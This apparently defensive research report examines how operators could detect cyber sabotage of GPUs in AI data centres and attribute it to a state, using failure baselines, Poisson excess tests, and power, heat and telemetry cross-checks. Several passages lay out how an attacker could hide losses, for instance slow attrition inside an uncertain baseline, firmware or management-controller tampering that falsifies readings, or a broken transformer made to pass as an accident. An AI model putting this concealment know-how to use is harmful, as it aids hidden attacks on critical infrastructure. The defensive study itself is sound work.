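# Detecting cyber sabotage of AI data centre hardware and attributing it to a state

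## AI data centres and the threat of sabotage

Cyber sabotage means deliberately damaging or disabling equipment through computer systems. In an AI data centre the obvious target would be the GPUs, the processors that do most of the computing when a company trains an AI model. (The name is short for graphics processing unit; here it also covers rival AI chips, such as Google's TPUs.)

A state destroying a rival's GPUs this way would raise the questions of whether the victim would notice, whether the attacker could make the monitoring hide the loss, and whether investigators could name the state responsible. An operator might find a thousand dead GPUs but blame a bad batch, or be certain of an attack but never learn who was behind it. Attribution is the judgement of who carried out an attack, and it ranges from identifying the machines the attacker used to identifying the government responsible.

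### Inside an AI data centre

The largest AI data centres hold hundreds of thousands of GPUs. Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations* summarises estimates by researchers at the University of Maryland and Sandia National Laboratory. They estimate that a standard cabinet holds four servers with 32 GPUs in total, and that Project Rainier, the Amazon and Anthropic site in Indiana, runs the equivalent of about 471,000 high-end processors and draws about 751 megawatts. A single rack of AI hardware draws between 30 and 250 kilowatts, and above 100 kilowatts it needs liquid cooling because air can no longer remove the heat.

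AI data centres differ from ordinary ones in how closely their GPUs work together. Fast links join the GPUs within a rack, a second network joins the racks, and the chips constantly exchange partial results during training. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft from the US standards agency NIST, describes sites where hardware fails daily and sometimes hourly, and where one failed server can halt a training run that lasts several weeks. Operators therefore save checkpoints, which are copies of the partly trained model from which they can restart.

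A GPU failure during a training run is easy to notice because it disrupts the job. But staff see such disruptions every day and have built software to work around them, so nobody finds one more failed GPU unusual.

Each server also carries a second, much smaller computer, the baseboard management controller. It has its own processor and usually its own network connection, and it keeps working when the main server is switched off. *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) explains that the controller monitors temperature, voltage and power, detects memory errors and checks the network connection. Administrators use it to restart a machine remotely or to install new firmware, the low-level software built into the hardware.

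Telemetry is the data that equipment reports about itself, such as temperature, power and errors. Operators collect it in-band, through the server's own operating system, and out-of-band, through the management controller. Having both routes is often a safeguard, because a fault in the operating system does not affect the controller's readings. However, the management controller can also change the machine it reports on. Guo and Tomlinson count tampering with firmware, including the controller's, among the most significant threats to these sites, partly because it sits below the operating system and can survive a complete reinstallation. An intruder at that level might be able to influence both the hardware and the readings that operators use to monitor it.

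The servers also depend on transformers, backup generators, pumps and chillers, and much of this equipment is run by industrial controllers of the kind found in factories. Mint points out in its coverage of recent attacks on data centres that damage to power distribution or cooling can put a site out of action even if every server is intact. When a hall of GPUs goes offline, the GPUs may therefore be destroyed or may only lack electricity. Replacing them takes months, while repairing the power supply takes hours or days, or longer if the broken part is a large transformer. NIST's draft by Guo and Tomlinson covers the computing side and leaves power and cooling to a separate project.

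The work of running the data centre is divided along similar lines. Administrators configure the cluster and assign work to it. A security operations centre watches the logs for intruders. Technicians replace failed parts, facilities engineers look after power and cooling, and the manufacturer may take back broken boards. These people do not all work for one company. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from a think tank that consulted 21 experts in cyber and hardware security, ranks weaknesses where responsibility is spread across several vendors and providers among the most urgent to fix. This division also matters after an attack, because the evidence will be spread across several firms' records. Some of these people are also potential suspects, since an administrator or contractor with legitimate access could do harm without breaking in.

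### Four kinds of attack

Writers on AI security often put quite different things under the word "attack", and the differences decide what an investigator should look for.

A thief who copies a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or other secrets leaves the originals in place and everything running. Signs of the theft would appear in network traffic and access logs rather than in the hardware.

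An attacker can also degrade a training run without damaging the GPUs, by covertly tampering with the data or the calculations so that the finished model performs worse than expected. The victim loses time, electricity and some confidence in its own researchers, who may spend weeks looking for a mistake they did not make.

From here on, "cyber sabotage" refers only to destroying hardware through computer systems. Software cannot repair the damaged equipment, so it has to be replaced.

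A physical strike by a drone, a missile or a person carrying tools can ruin as many GPUs as cyber sabotage can, but it leaves wreckage.

One operation could involve several of these. Harris and Harris relay a scenario from national security professionals in which China sees an American laboratory getting close to superintelligence, steals what it needs to reproduce the work, deniably sabotages the laboratory's further progress, and passes the stolen technology to its own companies. The scenario is hypothetical, but it gives someone investigating sabotage a reason to consider whether an earlier espionage case at the same site helped prepare for it.

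Harris and Harris, who run the consultancy Gladstone AI, visited a data centre with former special forces operators and asked its security lead how long recovery would take after a strike on one key component. He said "A year? Six months at least." He was talking about a physical attack on a facility worth about $2 billion. But the delay comes largely from supply, since many critical parts are on back-order for years, and a part destroyed by a cyberattack would be subject to the same wait. GPUs have their own supply chain, so the estimate is only a rough guide to how long they would take to replace.

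### Why a state might want to do it

The best-known argument comes from *Superintelligence Strategy*, published in March 2025 by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. The paper proposed Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), modelled on the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025).

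Hendrycks and colleagues define superintelligence as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. They argue that a state that built it and kept control could gain a decisive advantage over all others, perhaps even rivals with nuclear weapons. If the state lost control, everyone would be in danger, including the state itself. Either outcome would threaten its rivals' survival, so they have a reason to disable the project before it is finished. On this view, sabotage is relatively easy and protection is hard. Building a data centre deep underground could take three to five times as long and would not stop hackers or disloyal staff. A state that understands this should expect its bid for dominance to fail and should hesitate to make one. Hendrycks and colleagues hold that the leading AI powers are already in this position, without the need for a treaty.

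They arrange the possible attacks on an escalation ladder, from the mildest to the most severe:

| Rung | Examples that Hendrycks and colleagues give |
|---|---|
| Espionage | Spying on developers' communications, staff devices and facilities |
| Covert sabotage | Stealing model weights; secretly degrading training runs; making GPUs fail more often by cyberattack |
| Overt sabotage | Cyberattacks on data centres or their power plants; deleting code |
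| Kinetic attack | Physical strikes on data centres or their power plants |
| Broader hostilities | Large-scale attacks on many data centres; threats to assets unrelated to AI |

Destroying GPUs could fall on either of the two sabotage rungs. Modestly raising their failure rate would be covert, while a cyberattack that brought down the whole site would be overt. The difference is mostly whether the victim can tell that it has been attacked, so the strategy depends partly on how well the victim monitors its hardware.

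Hendrycks and colleagues compare hackers who covertly spoil a training run to Stuxnet, the malicious program that secretly sabotaged Iran's uranium enrichment. The comparison arguably suits breaking GPUs better, because Stuxnet damaged physical machines. Hendrycks and colleagues also see a diplomatic advantage in secrecy, because some cyberattacks leave few signs of intrusion and training is unpredictable enough even without interference to help conceal an attack.

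MAIM is an argument from incentives made by three people outside government, so it is poor evidence of what any particular state is planning. Whether such threats would deter anyone is also disputed. But attribution matters to potential victims too. Harris and Harris accept that nobody can build an impenetrable data centre, and instead ask for security good enough that attacks on major AI sites "are attributable", so that attackers have to fear retaliation.

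### What has happened so far

The destructive attacks on data centres reported in 2026 were physical. On 1 March, Iranian drones hit two Amazon Web Services sites in the United Arab Emirates, and debris from a downed drone damaged a third in Bahrain. According to Mint, the strikes wrecked equipment and cut electricity supplies, and the fire-suppression systems caused water damage. In September, Amazon said that it could not restore access to resources and data that existed only at two of the sites. Iran later threatened a $30 billion Stargate data centre in the Emirates, part of OpenAI's building programme, but did not strike it, according to Help Net Security.

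By the autumn Russia and Ukraine were hitting each other's data centres. In late September, *Russia bombs Ukrainian data centers in latest escalation* (Morales, 2026) reported that 100,000 Ukrainian households had lost their connection. Ukraine retaliated in October with drone strikes on the technology company Yandex, and many Russian services went down (Shilov, *Ukrainian drones hit Russia's Yandex data centers housing two top supercomputers*, 2026). The drones hit Sasovo on the night of the 7th and a site in the Kaluga region on the morning of the 9th. DCD's *Third strike on Yandex data center in Russia* also reports a strike in Vladimir. Doug Madory, an internet analyst interviewed in Stokel-Walker's *Наше цифрове життя все більше залежить від дата-центрів. Як ми їх захищаємо?*, expects 2026 to be the first year in which destroying data centres by drone became commonplace. *Why Data Centers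 Have Become Military Targets* (Hall, 2026) calls such attacks a new front in war.

Sasovo is the closest case to this report's subject because the site housed two supercomputers for AI work. Mynavi News' *ロシア大手ITサービス「Yandex」のデータセンター2拠点がドローン攻撃で損傷* (2026) puts their total at 2,688 Nvidia GPUs, based on specifications that Yandex published in 2021. When Yandex announced the damage, it was unclear whether the drones had destroyed any of the GPUs. Within a day or two, people outside the company knew that the building had been attacked and had a very good idea who was responsible, but unlike Yandex's engineers, they could not go in and inspect the hardware.

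The attackers in these cases were easy to identify. Russia even justified one of its strikes by arguing that Ukrainian military intelligence used the site. States already at war have less need to hide, and they can attack with drones. Cyber sabotage would presumably appeal more to a state that wants to slow a rival down without starting a war. According to Help Net Security, cyber intrusions and attacks on cooling or power controls also leave less evidence of who acted.

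A news search covering August to October 2026 found no confirmed case of a state destroying GPUs by cyberattack. That is a short period, and the search does not rule out cases in earlier years.

The nearest thing to a precedent is an account from the Harris brothers that TIME published in 2025. They had learned from national security officials and data centre operators of two incidents at AI data centres of top American technology companies. In one, attackers stole intellectual property. In the other, somebody attacked a specific component, and success would have taken the whole facility offline for months. TIME does not name the component or the attacker, or say whether the attempt was made over a network or by physical intrusion. The account is second-hand, but if accurate, it is evidence that someone has tried to disable an AI data centre. It does not establish that the attempt was a cyberattack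 on GPUs or that a state was responsible.

The lack of a public case is probably some evidence against a large, sudden attack, since thousands of GPUs failing together would disrupt customers and be difficult to keep quiet. It is very weak evidence against a small or slow attack, because the operator might have put the losses down to ordinary failures, or suspected sabotage and told nobody. IAPS found that most AI companies had no duty to report security incidents. It cites OpenAI, which suffered a significant breach in 2023 and chose not to notify the authorities. The company had judged that the intruder was acting alone, with no link to a foreign government. That attribution may well have been correct, but OpenAI made it without involving the authorities.

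## Measuring normal failures and spotting unusual losses

GPUs fail so often that one dead GPU is not evidence of sabotage, but an unusual number might be. To recognise an unusual number, an operator needs a baseline failure rate, which is the number of hardware failures per GPU per unit of time in ordinary operation.

### How often hardware fails

The best-known figures come from Meta's training of its Llama 3 language model. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days on up to 16,384 GPUs, or about one every three hours. Rates per GPU-year (one GPU running for a year) allow comparison between clusters of different sizes. Running 16,384 GPUs for 54 days amounts to about 2,424 GPU-years, so the Llama 3 rate is about 0.17 interruptions per GPU-year.

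Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) provides newer data from a smaller cluster in South Korea, where 504 Nvidia B200s, a more recent chip, were used to train a language model in late 2025. Lablup, whose software manages the cluster, recorded 17 failures in 55 days, or 0.22 per GPU-year. That rate is higher than in the Llama 3 data, but it is no reason to think that B200s are less reliable, because so few failures are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.13 to 0.36. Counting each affected server separately gives 21 failures and raises the rate to 0.28.

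Meta has since published figures for larger clusters. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) gives 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day for a job on about 32,000 GPUs, and one failure every 18 minutes at 100,000 GPUs. For jobs on only 1,024 GPUs, *TrainMover* (2024) cites a Meta figure of one failure every 7.9 hours.

| Cluster or job | What the source counts | Events per GPU-year |
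|---|---|---|
| Meta, about 32,000 GPUs (Salpekar and colleagues) | 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day | 0.10, assuming eight GPUs per server |
| Meta, 16,384 GPUs (*The Llama 3 Herd of Models*) | 419 interruptions in 54 days | 0.17 |
| South Korea, 504 GPUs (Lablup) | 17 failures in 55 days | 0.22 |
| Meta, 100,000 GPUs (Salpekar and colleagues) | One failure every 18 minutes | 0.29 |
| Meta, 1,024 GPUs (*TrainMover*) | One failure every 7.9 hours | 1.1 |

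So the rates differ about tenfold within a single company. Some of that comes from differences in definition, and some from the hardware and how much work engineers have put into it. Salpekar and colleagues say that faulty GPU computation fell from first to fourth among their causes of interruptions after engineers dealt with specific faults and removed malfunctioning GPUs. Meanwhile, faults in devices on the servers' internal connections rose from a negligible share to 18% of the total. On another cluster of thousands of GPUs, engineers cut the daily failure rate from 2% to 0.1%, according to the *BlueLM-2.5-3B Technical Report* (2025).

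The useful baseline for an operator's failure rate is its own records for the same kind of hardware at a similar age. An operator that used someone else's baseline could easily miss a doubling of failures or mistake normal failures for an attack.

### How many GPUs actually die

Most interruptions do not involve a dead GPU. The Llama 3 list includes 54 software bugs, 35 faulty network switches or cables and 32 cases of unplanned maintenance. GPU problems account for 268 of the 419, or 64%. (*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* gives 58.7%, apparently because it prints the share of its largest category, 148 faulty GPUs, as 30.1% when it should be 35%.)

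Many of the GPUs that caused those 268 interruptions probably returned to service. Lablup lists the standard response to each error code that its GPUs produced. Some errors only require restarting the program, while others require an administrator to reset the GPU or reboot the server. None of the listed codes automatically requires replacing the GPU.

The same machine can also fail repeatedly. One of Lablup's servers failed three times in six weeks. Salpekar and colleagues traced 37 interruptions from numerical errors to seven servers. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) reports the most extreme case. Over 855 days on Delta, a supercomputer at the University of Illinois, a single GPU produced 99% of the 38,905 memory errors that the hardware had failed to contain.

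Tom's Hardware's *Datacenter GPU service life can be surprisingly short* gives a widely circulated estimate that about 9% of GPUs fail each year. It adds the 148 interruptions from faulty GPUs during Llama 3's training to the 72 from faulty GPU memory, and counts each interruption as a failed GPU. Many of those GPUs probably recovered, so 9% is likely too high as a replacement rate.

Good replacement figures are surprisingly hard to find, and what exists is patchy:

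- Cui and colleagues found that four of Delta's 848 older GPUs had run out of spare memory to replace faulty sections, one of the clearer signs that a GPU needs replacing. That is about 0.2% a year, but it covers only one way for a GPU to die.
- *Terrestrial GPU Annual Failure Rate*, an unsigned web page, cites eight failures of the same kind on 608 newer H100 GPUs in 146 days. It converts them to 3.3% a year and uses 4% for permanent failures of all kinds. The conversion treats eight failures as eight GPUs, which is risky, because Delta's older GPUs had 35 such failures and only four GPUs were affected.
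- Lablup describes one GPU replacement in about 76 GPU-years. That would be 1.3% a year, but a single case is compatible with anything from almost zero to about 7%.
- *ReviveMoE* (2026) relays hardware failure rates of 2–5% a month at IBM, many of them needing repair by the vendor. If the percentages refer to servers with eight GPUs, and each failure kills at most one GPU, then at most 3–7.5% of GPUs die each year.

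*GPU Useful Life*, also unsigned, cites the analyst Dylan Patel as saying that 15% of Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs, the generation that includes the B200, have to go back to the manufacturer, mostly because of early defects. This claim is second-hand and unconfirmed, but if it is roughly right, a normal failure rate in a new site's first months would look alarming at an older site. For older GPUs, Goedecke's *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years* cites a February 2026 claim by the head of Amazon Web Services that the company had never retired a server with A100 GPUs, a model released in 2020. However, the company may have replaced GPUs inside those servers.

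I would not put much weight on any one of these numbers. The calculations below use 4% a year for illustration, but the true figure for a particular site could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 9%.

### Why operators notice losses

A single failure can halt synchronised training because each GPU has to finish its share of a step before the others can move on. When Lablup's cluster went back to its last checkpoint, it lost an average of about an hour of completed work and took about another half an hour to load everything again.

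Software can also find the faulty server quickly. Meta's tool collects records from all GPUs every 5 to 20 seconds and identifies which ones the others are waiting for. Salpekar and colleagues tested it by deliberately causing about 1,500 failures, and it identified the right server 97.8% of the time.

But software that works around failures also makes them harder to notice. Salpekar and colleagues divide the GPUs into groups of several thousand, each of which trains its own copy of the model and regularly shares its results with the other groups. If a GPU fails, its group drops out and restarts while the rest carry on. At around 100,000 GPUs, this raised the share of time spent on useful training from 44% to 80%. The software still has to detect that a GPU is missing, but the failure is less likely to stall the whole job and draw engineers' attention. Even during the older Llama 3 run, automation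 handled nearly all issues, and engineers had to intervene significantly only three times.

A loss that nobody notices at first should still show up when spares run low. Lablup's cluster had 63 servers and needed 60 for its main job. Technicians once replaced some hardware but nobody renewed the software licences, so the cluster had fewer than 60 working servers and the job failed to restart for hours. Larger operators keep more in reserve, and Cui and colleagues estimate that they need 5–20% extra capacity to cope with GPU failures. At 4% a year, ordinary permanent failures would take 15 months to use up a 5% reserve if nobody replaced anything, while an attack could use it up in a day.

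Replacing dead GPUs usually involves another company. *SIGMA* (2025) describes a cluster of about 2,000 AI chips where repair times depended mainly on the outside firm that serviced the chips. A sudden loss of many GPUs would therefore create a queue of repairs and an unusual number of claims on the manufacturer, even if the operator's dashboards looked normal.

Operators can more easily lose track of GPUs that are not part of a large training job. At the time of Cui and colleagues' study, Delta's newest GPUs were busy only 20% of the time on average, and some had no work at all. A GPU could fail weeks before anyone tried to use it. On one of Delta's older GPUs, a memory error persisted for 17 days and generated over a million log entries because no monitoring prompted staff to reset it.

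Hardware that slows down without stopping is also hard to detect. *MCCL* (2026) warns that degraded network parts can slow training for thousands of steps. Lablup's operators did not record the speed of each step, so they noticed slow servers only when one session ran more slowly than another. Silent data corruption, in which a GPU returns wrong results without reporting an error, might not appear in the failure count.

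### Testing for an excess

Suppose an operator has a reasonable baseline and sees more failures than usual. How many more should worry it?

The standard starting point is the Poisson distribution, which describes how many events happen in a period if they occur independently and at a constant average rate. For N GPUs with a failure rate r over a time t, the expected number of failures is λ = N × r × t. The probability of exactly k failures is:

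P(k) = e^(−λ) × λ^k / k!

Daily failure counts typically vary around the normal rate, λ, by about √λ. To test for an excess, the operator uses this rate to calculate the probabilities of the observed count and all higher counts, then adds them up. A very small total means that the normal rate would rarely produce that many failures in a day.

A site with 100,000 GPUs that loses 4% of them each year would lose 4,000 a year, or about 11 a day, with a standard deviation of 3.3. The probability of losing 20 or more in a day is about 0.9%, so the operator should expect about three such days a year without any attack. The probability of losing 24 or more is about 0.05%, which should happen about once in six years. An alarm set at 24 losses a day would catch any sudden attack large enough to be worth mounting.

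The daily alarm would be much worse at catching a slow attack. If an attacker made five extra GPUs fail each day, the average would rise from 11 to 16, and the alarm would go off only about once a month. Staff might well dismiss it. Over 30 days, though, the operator would expect 330 failures with a standard deviation of 18, and could set an alarm at about 390 with a false-alarm probability of roughly one in 1,000. The attack would bring the total to around 480. A longer window makes the attack easier to detect because the extra failures grow in proportion to the window's length, while random variation grows only with its square root.

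Unfortunately, real failures are not independent. They cluster in several ways:

- **Batch.** GPUs or other parts from the same production run, or with the same firmware, can share a defect. Salpekar and colleagues blame a growing number of storage-drive failures on one firmware bug.
- **Rack and server.** Neighbouring GPUs share power, cooling and connections. Cui and colleagues recorded 35 connection errors that each affected all eight GPUs in a server, and on the older Titan supercomputer GPUs lasted longer where the cooling air arrived first, as Goedecke notes.
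- **Age and history.** Most of the severe memory faults on Delta's older GPUs occurred while staff were still testing the system. The BlueLM report adds that machines which have failed before are more likely to fail again, even after repair.

Clustering makes bad months more common than the Poisson formula predicts. If GPUs always failed in groups of eight, to take an extreme example, the average would still be 330 a month, but the spread would be almost three times as large, and an equally strict alarm would have to be set at about 500. The monthly total of 480 during the attack would no longer trigger it. The operator could still catch the attack over three months, because the total would be about 1,440, which is above the three-month alarm level of around 1,280.

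Waiting does not fix an uncertain baseline. If the operator knows only that its normal failure rate is between 3% and 5%, anything up to about 5,000 failures a year looks acceptable. If the true rate is 4%, an attacker could add 1,000 failures a year indefinitely without leaving that range. The quality of the baseline therefore limits how much an attacker can hide, probably more than the choice of statistical test does.

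An operator can fix some of these problems by measuring the scatter in its own past counts instead of assuming √λ, counting each dead GPU once, and comparing GPUs of the same batch and age. It should also keep a trusted reference period, because if it recalculates "normal" every month from the latest data, a slow attack will gradually become part of the baseline.

Checking smaller groups makes it easier to find a local problem but produces more false alarms. An operator that tested 100 groups of racks every day, with a one-in-1,000 chance of a false alarm per test, would get one about every ten days. Staff can use the test to decide where to look, but not to determine why the GPUs died.

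Lablup looked for warning signs that appear before a GPU fails. Its cluster collected 751 metrics, including temperature, power, memory errors and network traffic, and about 305 of them were relevant and active. Lablup took ten GPU failures with a known time and place and compared the affected server with the 59 healthy ones doing the same work. No single metric stood out consistently. In some cases the number of signals reaching the server's main processor fell sharply. In others, requests to the storage system suddenly took longer. Even when the same server failed twice with the same type of fault, the metrics that stood out most were different.

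Many of the signals appeared only at the moment of failure. Lablup is still looking for a useful combination of metrics, and ten cases are too few to rule one out. Still, a GPU that fails without warning should not make an investigator suspicious for that reason alone, since ordinary GPUs often do the same. One of Lablup's GPUs showed no error code before the server stopped recognising it, although its memory had been repairing itself more and more often for weeks. The monitoring recorded these repairs but did not treat them as a failure.

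### The trade-off between effect and concealment

An attacker who wants to go unnoticed can destroy only a small share of the GPUs. Whether that is worth doing depends on how quickly the victim can make up the loss.

Suppose a company's computing power grows by a factor of g each year, and a fraction f survives an attack. After t years, the company has f × g^t of what it had before. It is back where it started when this equals 1, which gives:

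t = ln(1/f) / ln(g)

With g = 2.5, an illustrative rate for a fast-growing AI developer, losing 5% sets the developer back about 20 days and losing half sets it back about nine months. The table compares these delays with ordinary failures at 4% a year.

| Share of GPUs destroyed | Delay | Time in which ordinary failures would kill as many |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4 days | 3 months |
| 5% | 20 days | 15 months |
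| 10% | 6 weeks | 2.5 years |
| 50% | 9 months | 12.5 years |
| 90% | 2.5 years | 22.5 years |

Covert sabotage does not seem to achieve much if the aim is to remove computing power. The 1,000 extra GPUs that an attacker could destroy each year without standing out from an uncertain baseline are 1% of the site, and losing them would cause a delay of about four days. A delay of several months would require destroying more GPUs than normally fail in a decade, which is too many to pass for a bad month, even if normal failures cluster. Hendrycks and colleagues list making GPUs fail more often among the covert options in MAIM.

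The share of GPUs destroyed also has to be measured against all the GPUs the rival can use. If a company has ten equal sites, destroying half the GPUs at one of them removes only 5% of its total.

The formula makes the strong assumptions that all GPUs are interchangeable and that only computing power limits progress. It also assumes that the company's purchases shrink in proportion to its surviving stock, so that losing half its GPUs halves what it adds afterwards. This may overstate the recovery time, because the company could already have most of its new GPUs on order. If deliveries continued as planned, it would recover from a 50% loss in a little over five months and from a 90% loss in about eight. A shortage of replacement GPUs, however, would slow recovery.

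In a more detailed July 2026 model of military strikes on AI computing power, which covers whole countries and includes progress in algorithms, new supply also makes up for much of the damage. Destroying 50–90% of a country's existing computing power has very little effect on its overall timeline, because each year's new chips outnumber the old ones. Also striking chip factories causes longer delays, but never more than three years when the strikes come in the last year before superintelligence. The victim can cancel much of the damage by giving most of its surviving chips to its leading company.

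The model assumes that the victim keeps racing and that funding for new data centres continues, and both assumptions could be wrong after a real attack. It also concerns missile strikes, where concealment is irrelevant. But the loss of a GPU is the same whether software or a missile destroys it, so the results are a useful check on the simple formula. They suggest that the table above overstates the delay from large one-off losses if the victim is determined to continue.

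A reasonable objection to relying on averages is that a small loss could matter a lot at a critical moment. If one rival is three weeks ahead of the other, a 20-day delay to the leader takes away almost the whole lead.

That is possible, but the victim could respond by moving GPUs from serving customers to training. The July 2026 model assumes that the leading company uses 37% of its most advanced computing power to serve customers, so a company in a tight race could make up a 5% loss without waiting for new GPUs, although this would annoy its customers. The attacker would also need to know when the critical moment was.

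A stronger version of the objection is about interruptions. Salpekar and colleagues calculate that with conventional synchronised training on 100,000 GPUs, a failure every 18 minutes and a ten-minute recovery leave only eight minutes for useful work. If failures came twice as often, the nine minutes between them would be too short for recovery, and training would barely advance. This could happen even if very few GPUs were lost.

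So the formula can badly underestimate the harm from frequent failures. But this kind of attack would be hard to hide, because failures would rise from 80 a day to 160, and the daily count usually varies by only about nine, or 25 if failures come in groups of eight. Fault-tolerant training also reduces the damage. With Salpekar and colleagues' three-minute recovery, the same doubling would still leave about two thirds of the time for useful work.

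Scarce parts are a more serious problem for the simple trade-off. In the formula, f is the fraction of GPUs that can still run, whether or not the attacker has damaged the rest. Suppose an attacker breaks one key part of the power or cooling system at a site with 30% of a company's GPUs, without damaging any of the GPUs. Suppose also that replacing the part takes six months to a year, as the security lead interviewed by Harris and Harris estimated for one component. The company would need almost five months to regain that capacity elsewhere.

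An attacker could not hide the shutdown of a whole site, but it might not need to. One broken transformer or pump is much easier to explain as an accident than 30,000 dead GPUs, and the sabotage could go undetected if the operator blamed the supplier.

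## Checking from independent records that the hardware works

An operator has to know which GPUs still work before counting failures. A dashboard may show 100,000 healthy GPUs but draw on a single source of data, so a fault or an intruder in that source would make the whole display wrong. An operator can guard against this with an independent record, a reading that stays accurate even if someone has compromised the system behind another reading.

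Records that look separate may share a weakness. For example, an electricity meter does not depend on a server's operating system, but it may send its readings through the same building control system as the coolant sensors. Anyone comparing such records therefore needs to know who manages each one and what else would fail with it.

### What the records measure

| Record | What it measures | How often and how accurately | Who controls it | What could fail with it |
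|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training progress and job logs | Completed steps, speed, error messages, servers in use | Every step; most errors appear within a minute, but a stalled job can stay silent for up to an hour | The AI developer's training team and the cluster's administrators | In-band telemetry, because both depend on the server's operating system |
| In-band GPU telemetry | Temperature, power, memory errors, error codes | Every few seconds; misses many faults outside the GPU | Cluster administrators | Job logs and anything else in the same monitoring system |
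| Out-of-band controllers | Server temperature, power draw, fan speed | Seconds to minutes; cannot show whether results are correct | Whoever runs the management network | Controllers with the same firmware in other servers |
| Network traffic | Data passing between servers, as counted by switches | Continuously; counts data accurately but cannot show whether it is correct | Network engineers | Controller readings, if both travel over the management network |
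| Rack and site power meters | Electricity used | Seconds for many rack meters, often 15 minutes for billing; errors of around 1% are plausible | Facilities engineers; the utility for the main meter | Coolant sensors on the same building control system |
| Coolant flow and temperature | Heat removed | Seconds to minutes; lags behind changes in power | Facilities engineers or a cooling contractor | Power meters on the same building control system |
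| Repair tickets | Parts that technicians remove | Hours to days; includes some healthy parts | The operator's technicians | Monitoring software, if it opens the tickets |
| Vendor returns | Boards that reach the manufacturer | Weeks to months; often without a clear diagnosis | The manufacturer or a repair firm | Repair tickets, because technicians decide what to send |

The intervals and accuracies for controllers, meters and coolant sensors are approximate, because they depend on the equipment and how the operator has set it up.

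A training job usually gives the first sign of trouble. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) covers three months of incidents at the Chinese technology company. Most failures produced an error message, which ByteDance's software typically detected in about a minute. Finding the faulty machine took another 2 to 15 minutes. But in about 10% of incidents the job hung, and a hung job writes nothing to its log until the communication software times out, after 30 or 60 minutes.

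Job logs are much worse at showing whether hardware has broken. ByteDance's records list only 76 of roughly 55,000 incidents as an unavailable GPU. The same symptom can also have different causes. Wan and colleagues investigated 62 cases in which large jobs tried to use memory incorrectly, and traced 21 to the infrastructure and 41 to the users' own code. Cui and colleagues report that about a quarter of jobs on the Delta supercomputer failed, both on servers with GPUs and on servers without them.

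In-band telemetry is collected closer to the GPU, but it also misses some failures. Lablup relied mainly on error codes from the GPU driver, and 7 of the 17 failures on its cluster produced no code. The driver cannot report a network card that drops out, and it gives no error code when the connection between a GPU and its server slows down.

Network switches can fill part of this gap. When a dead GPU stalls a synchronised job, traffic between the servers drops. Wan and colleagues note that MegaScale, an earlier ByteDance system, used these drops to detect hung jobs before the timeout. Engineers still had to work out which machine had caused the hang.

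The management controller is most useful alongside the server's own telemetry. If the operating system reports eight busy GPUs while the controller reports the power draw and fan speed of an idle machine, one of the two must be wrong.

Having more people look at the data does not make it more independent. Five organisations shared one monitoring system for Lablup's cluster. This helped them trace a storage problem that appeared only when about 60 servers ran together, and Lablup thinks no single team could have isolated it. But if that system had received false data, all five would have seen the same false data.

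Repair tickets are slower, and they cover suspect hardware as well as damaged hardware. ByteDance sometimes removes a whole group of suspect servers from a job, because thousands of GPUs would sit idle while engineers looked for the faulty server. On Lablup's cluster, three of the 63 servers accounted for more than half of all exclusions from training, and some exclusions were only precautions. An investigator who counted every excluded GPU as dead would greatly overestimate the losses.

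The manufacturer's findings are valuable because they come from outside the site, but they are often inconclusive. *Silent Data Corruption by 10× Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing* (Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues, 2025) reports that Google replaces most defective chips without a full diagnosis because it is cheaper, and sends less than 10% back for detailed analysis. Vendors could not reproduce any fault in 36% of the chips sent back, and another 7% were damaged in transit.

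"No trouble found" is therefore weak evidence that a chip was healthy. But Google chooses unusual cases for analysis, so a batch of plainly destroyed GPUs should be easier to diagnose. Even so, an investigator should test and photograph the boards on site before anyone ships them.

### Balancing power against heat

Power and heat readings provide a check that does not depend on the servers' software. Nearly all the electricity that a computer uses turns into heat, and in a liquid-cooled data centre water carries most of it away. The heat leaving the building should therefore match the power coming in. For water, the formula is:

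Q = m × c × ΔT

Q is the heat the water removes each second, in watts, and m is the mass of water flowing past each second. c is the energy needed to warm one kilogram of water by one degree, about 4,186 joules. ΔT is the water's outlet temperature minus its inlet temperature, in kelvins (K), which are the same size as degrees Celsius.

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, equate 10 megawatts with roughly 10,000 Nvidia H100 GPUs. This is one kilowatt per GPU, which must also cover the GPU's share of the rest of the server. If water absorbs all the heat and warms by 10 K, the required flow is 10,000,000 ÷ (4,186 × 10), or about 239 kilograms per second.

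If servers containing 1,000 of these GPUs shut down, the metered power draw falls by about 1 megawatt. If the cooling water keeps flowing at the same rate, it warms by only 9 K.

An operator that watched only the temperature could miss this, because some cooling systems adjust their pumps to keep the temperature rise constant. The water would still warm by 10 K, but the flow would fall to about 215 kilograms per second. The loss might be smaller than 1 megawatt if the GPUs failed while the rest of each server stayed on.

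The smallest loss the heat balance can reveal depends on the accuracy of the instruments. If the flow meter is off by 1% and each of the two thermometers by 0.1 K, and these errors are independent, the heat estimate is uncertain by about 1.7%, equivalent to the heat from 170 GPUs. The balance would therefore reveal a loss of 1,000 GPUs but not one of 50. The operator can detect smaller losses by comparing readings from the same instruments over time, since a constant error cancels out.

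Meters on individual racks are far more sensitive than a meter for the whole site. One dead GPU in a rack of 32 removes up to 3% of the rack's power, but only 0.01% of the power of a site with 10,000 GPUs. Rack meters also show which rack lost power, so a technician can inspect it.

The harder problem is that training makes power use swing widely. GPUs draw more power while they calculate than while they wait for data from one another. When a large job stops to restart from a checkpoint, thousands of GPUs can go idle together, and the drop in power may be much larger than the loss the operator is looking for.

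The operator therefore needs to compare the meters with the work that the GPUs should be doing:

Expected power = busy GPUs × power when busy + idle GPUs × power when idle

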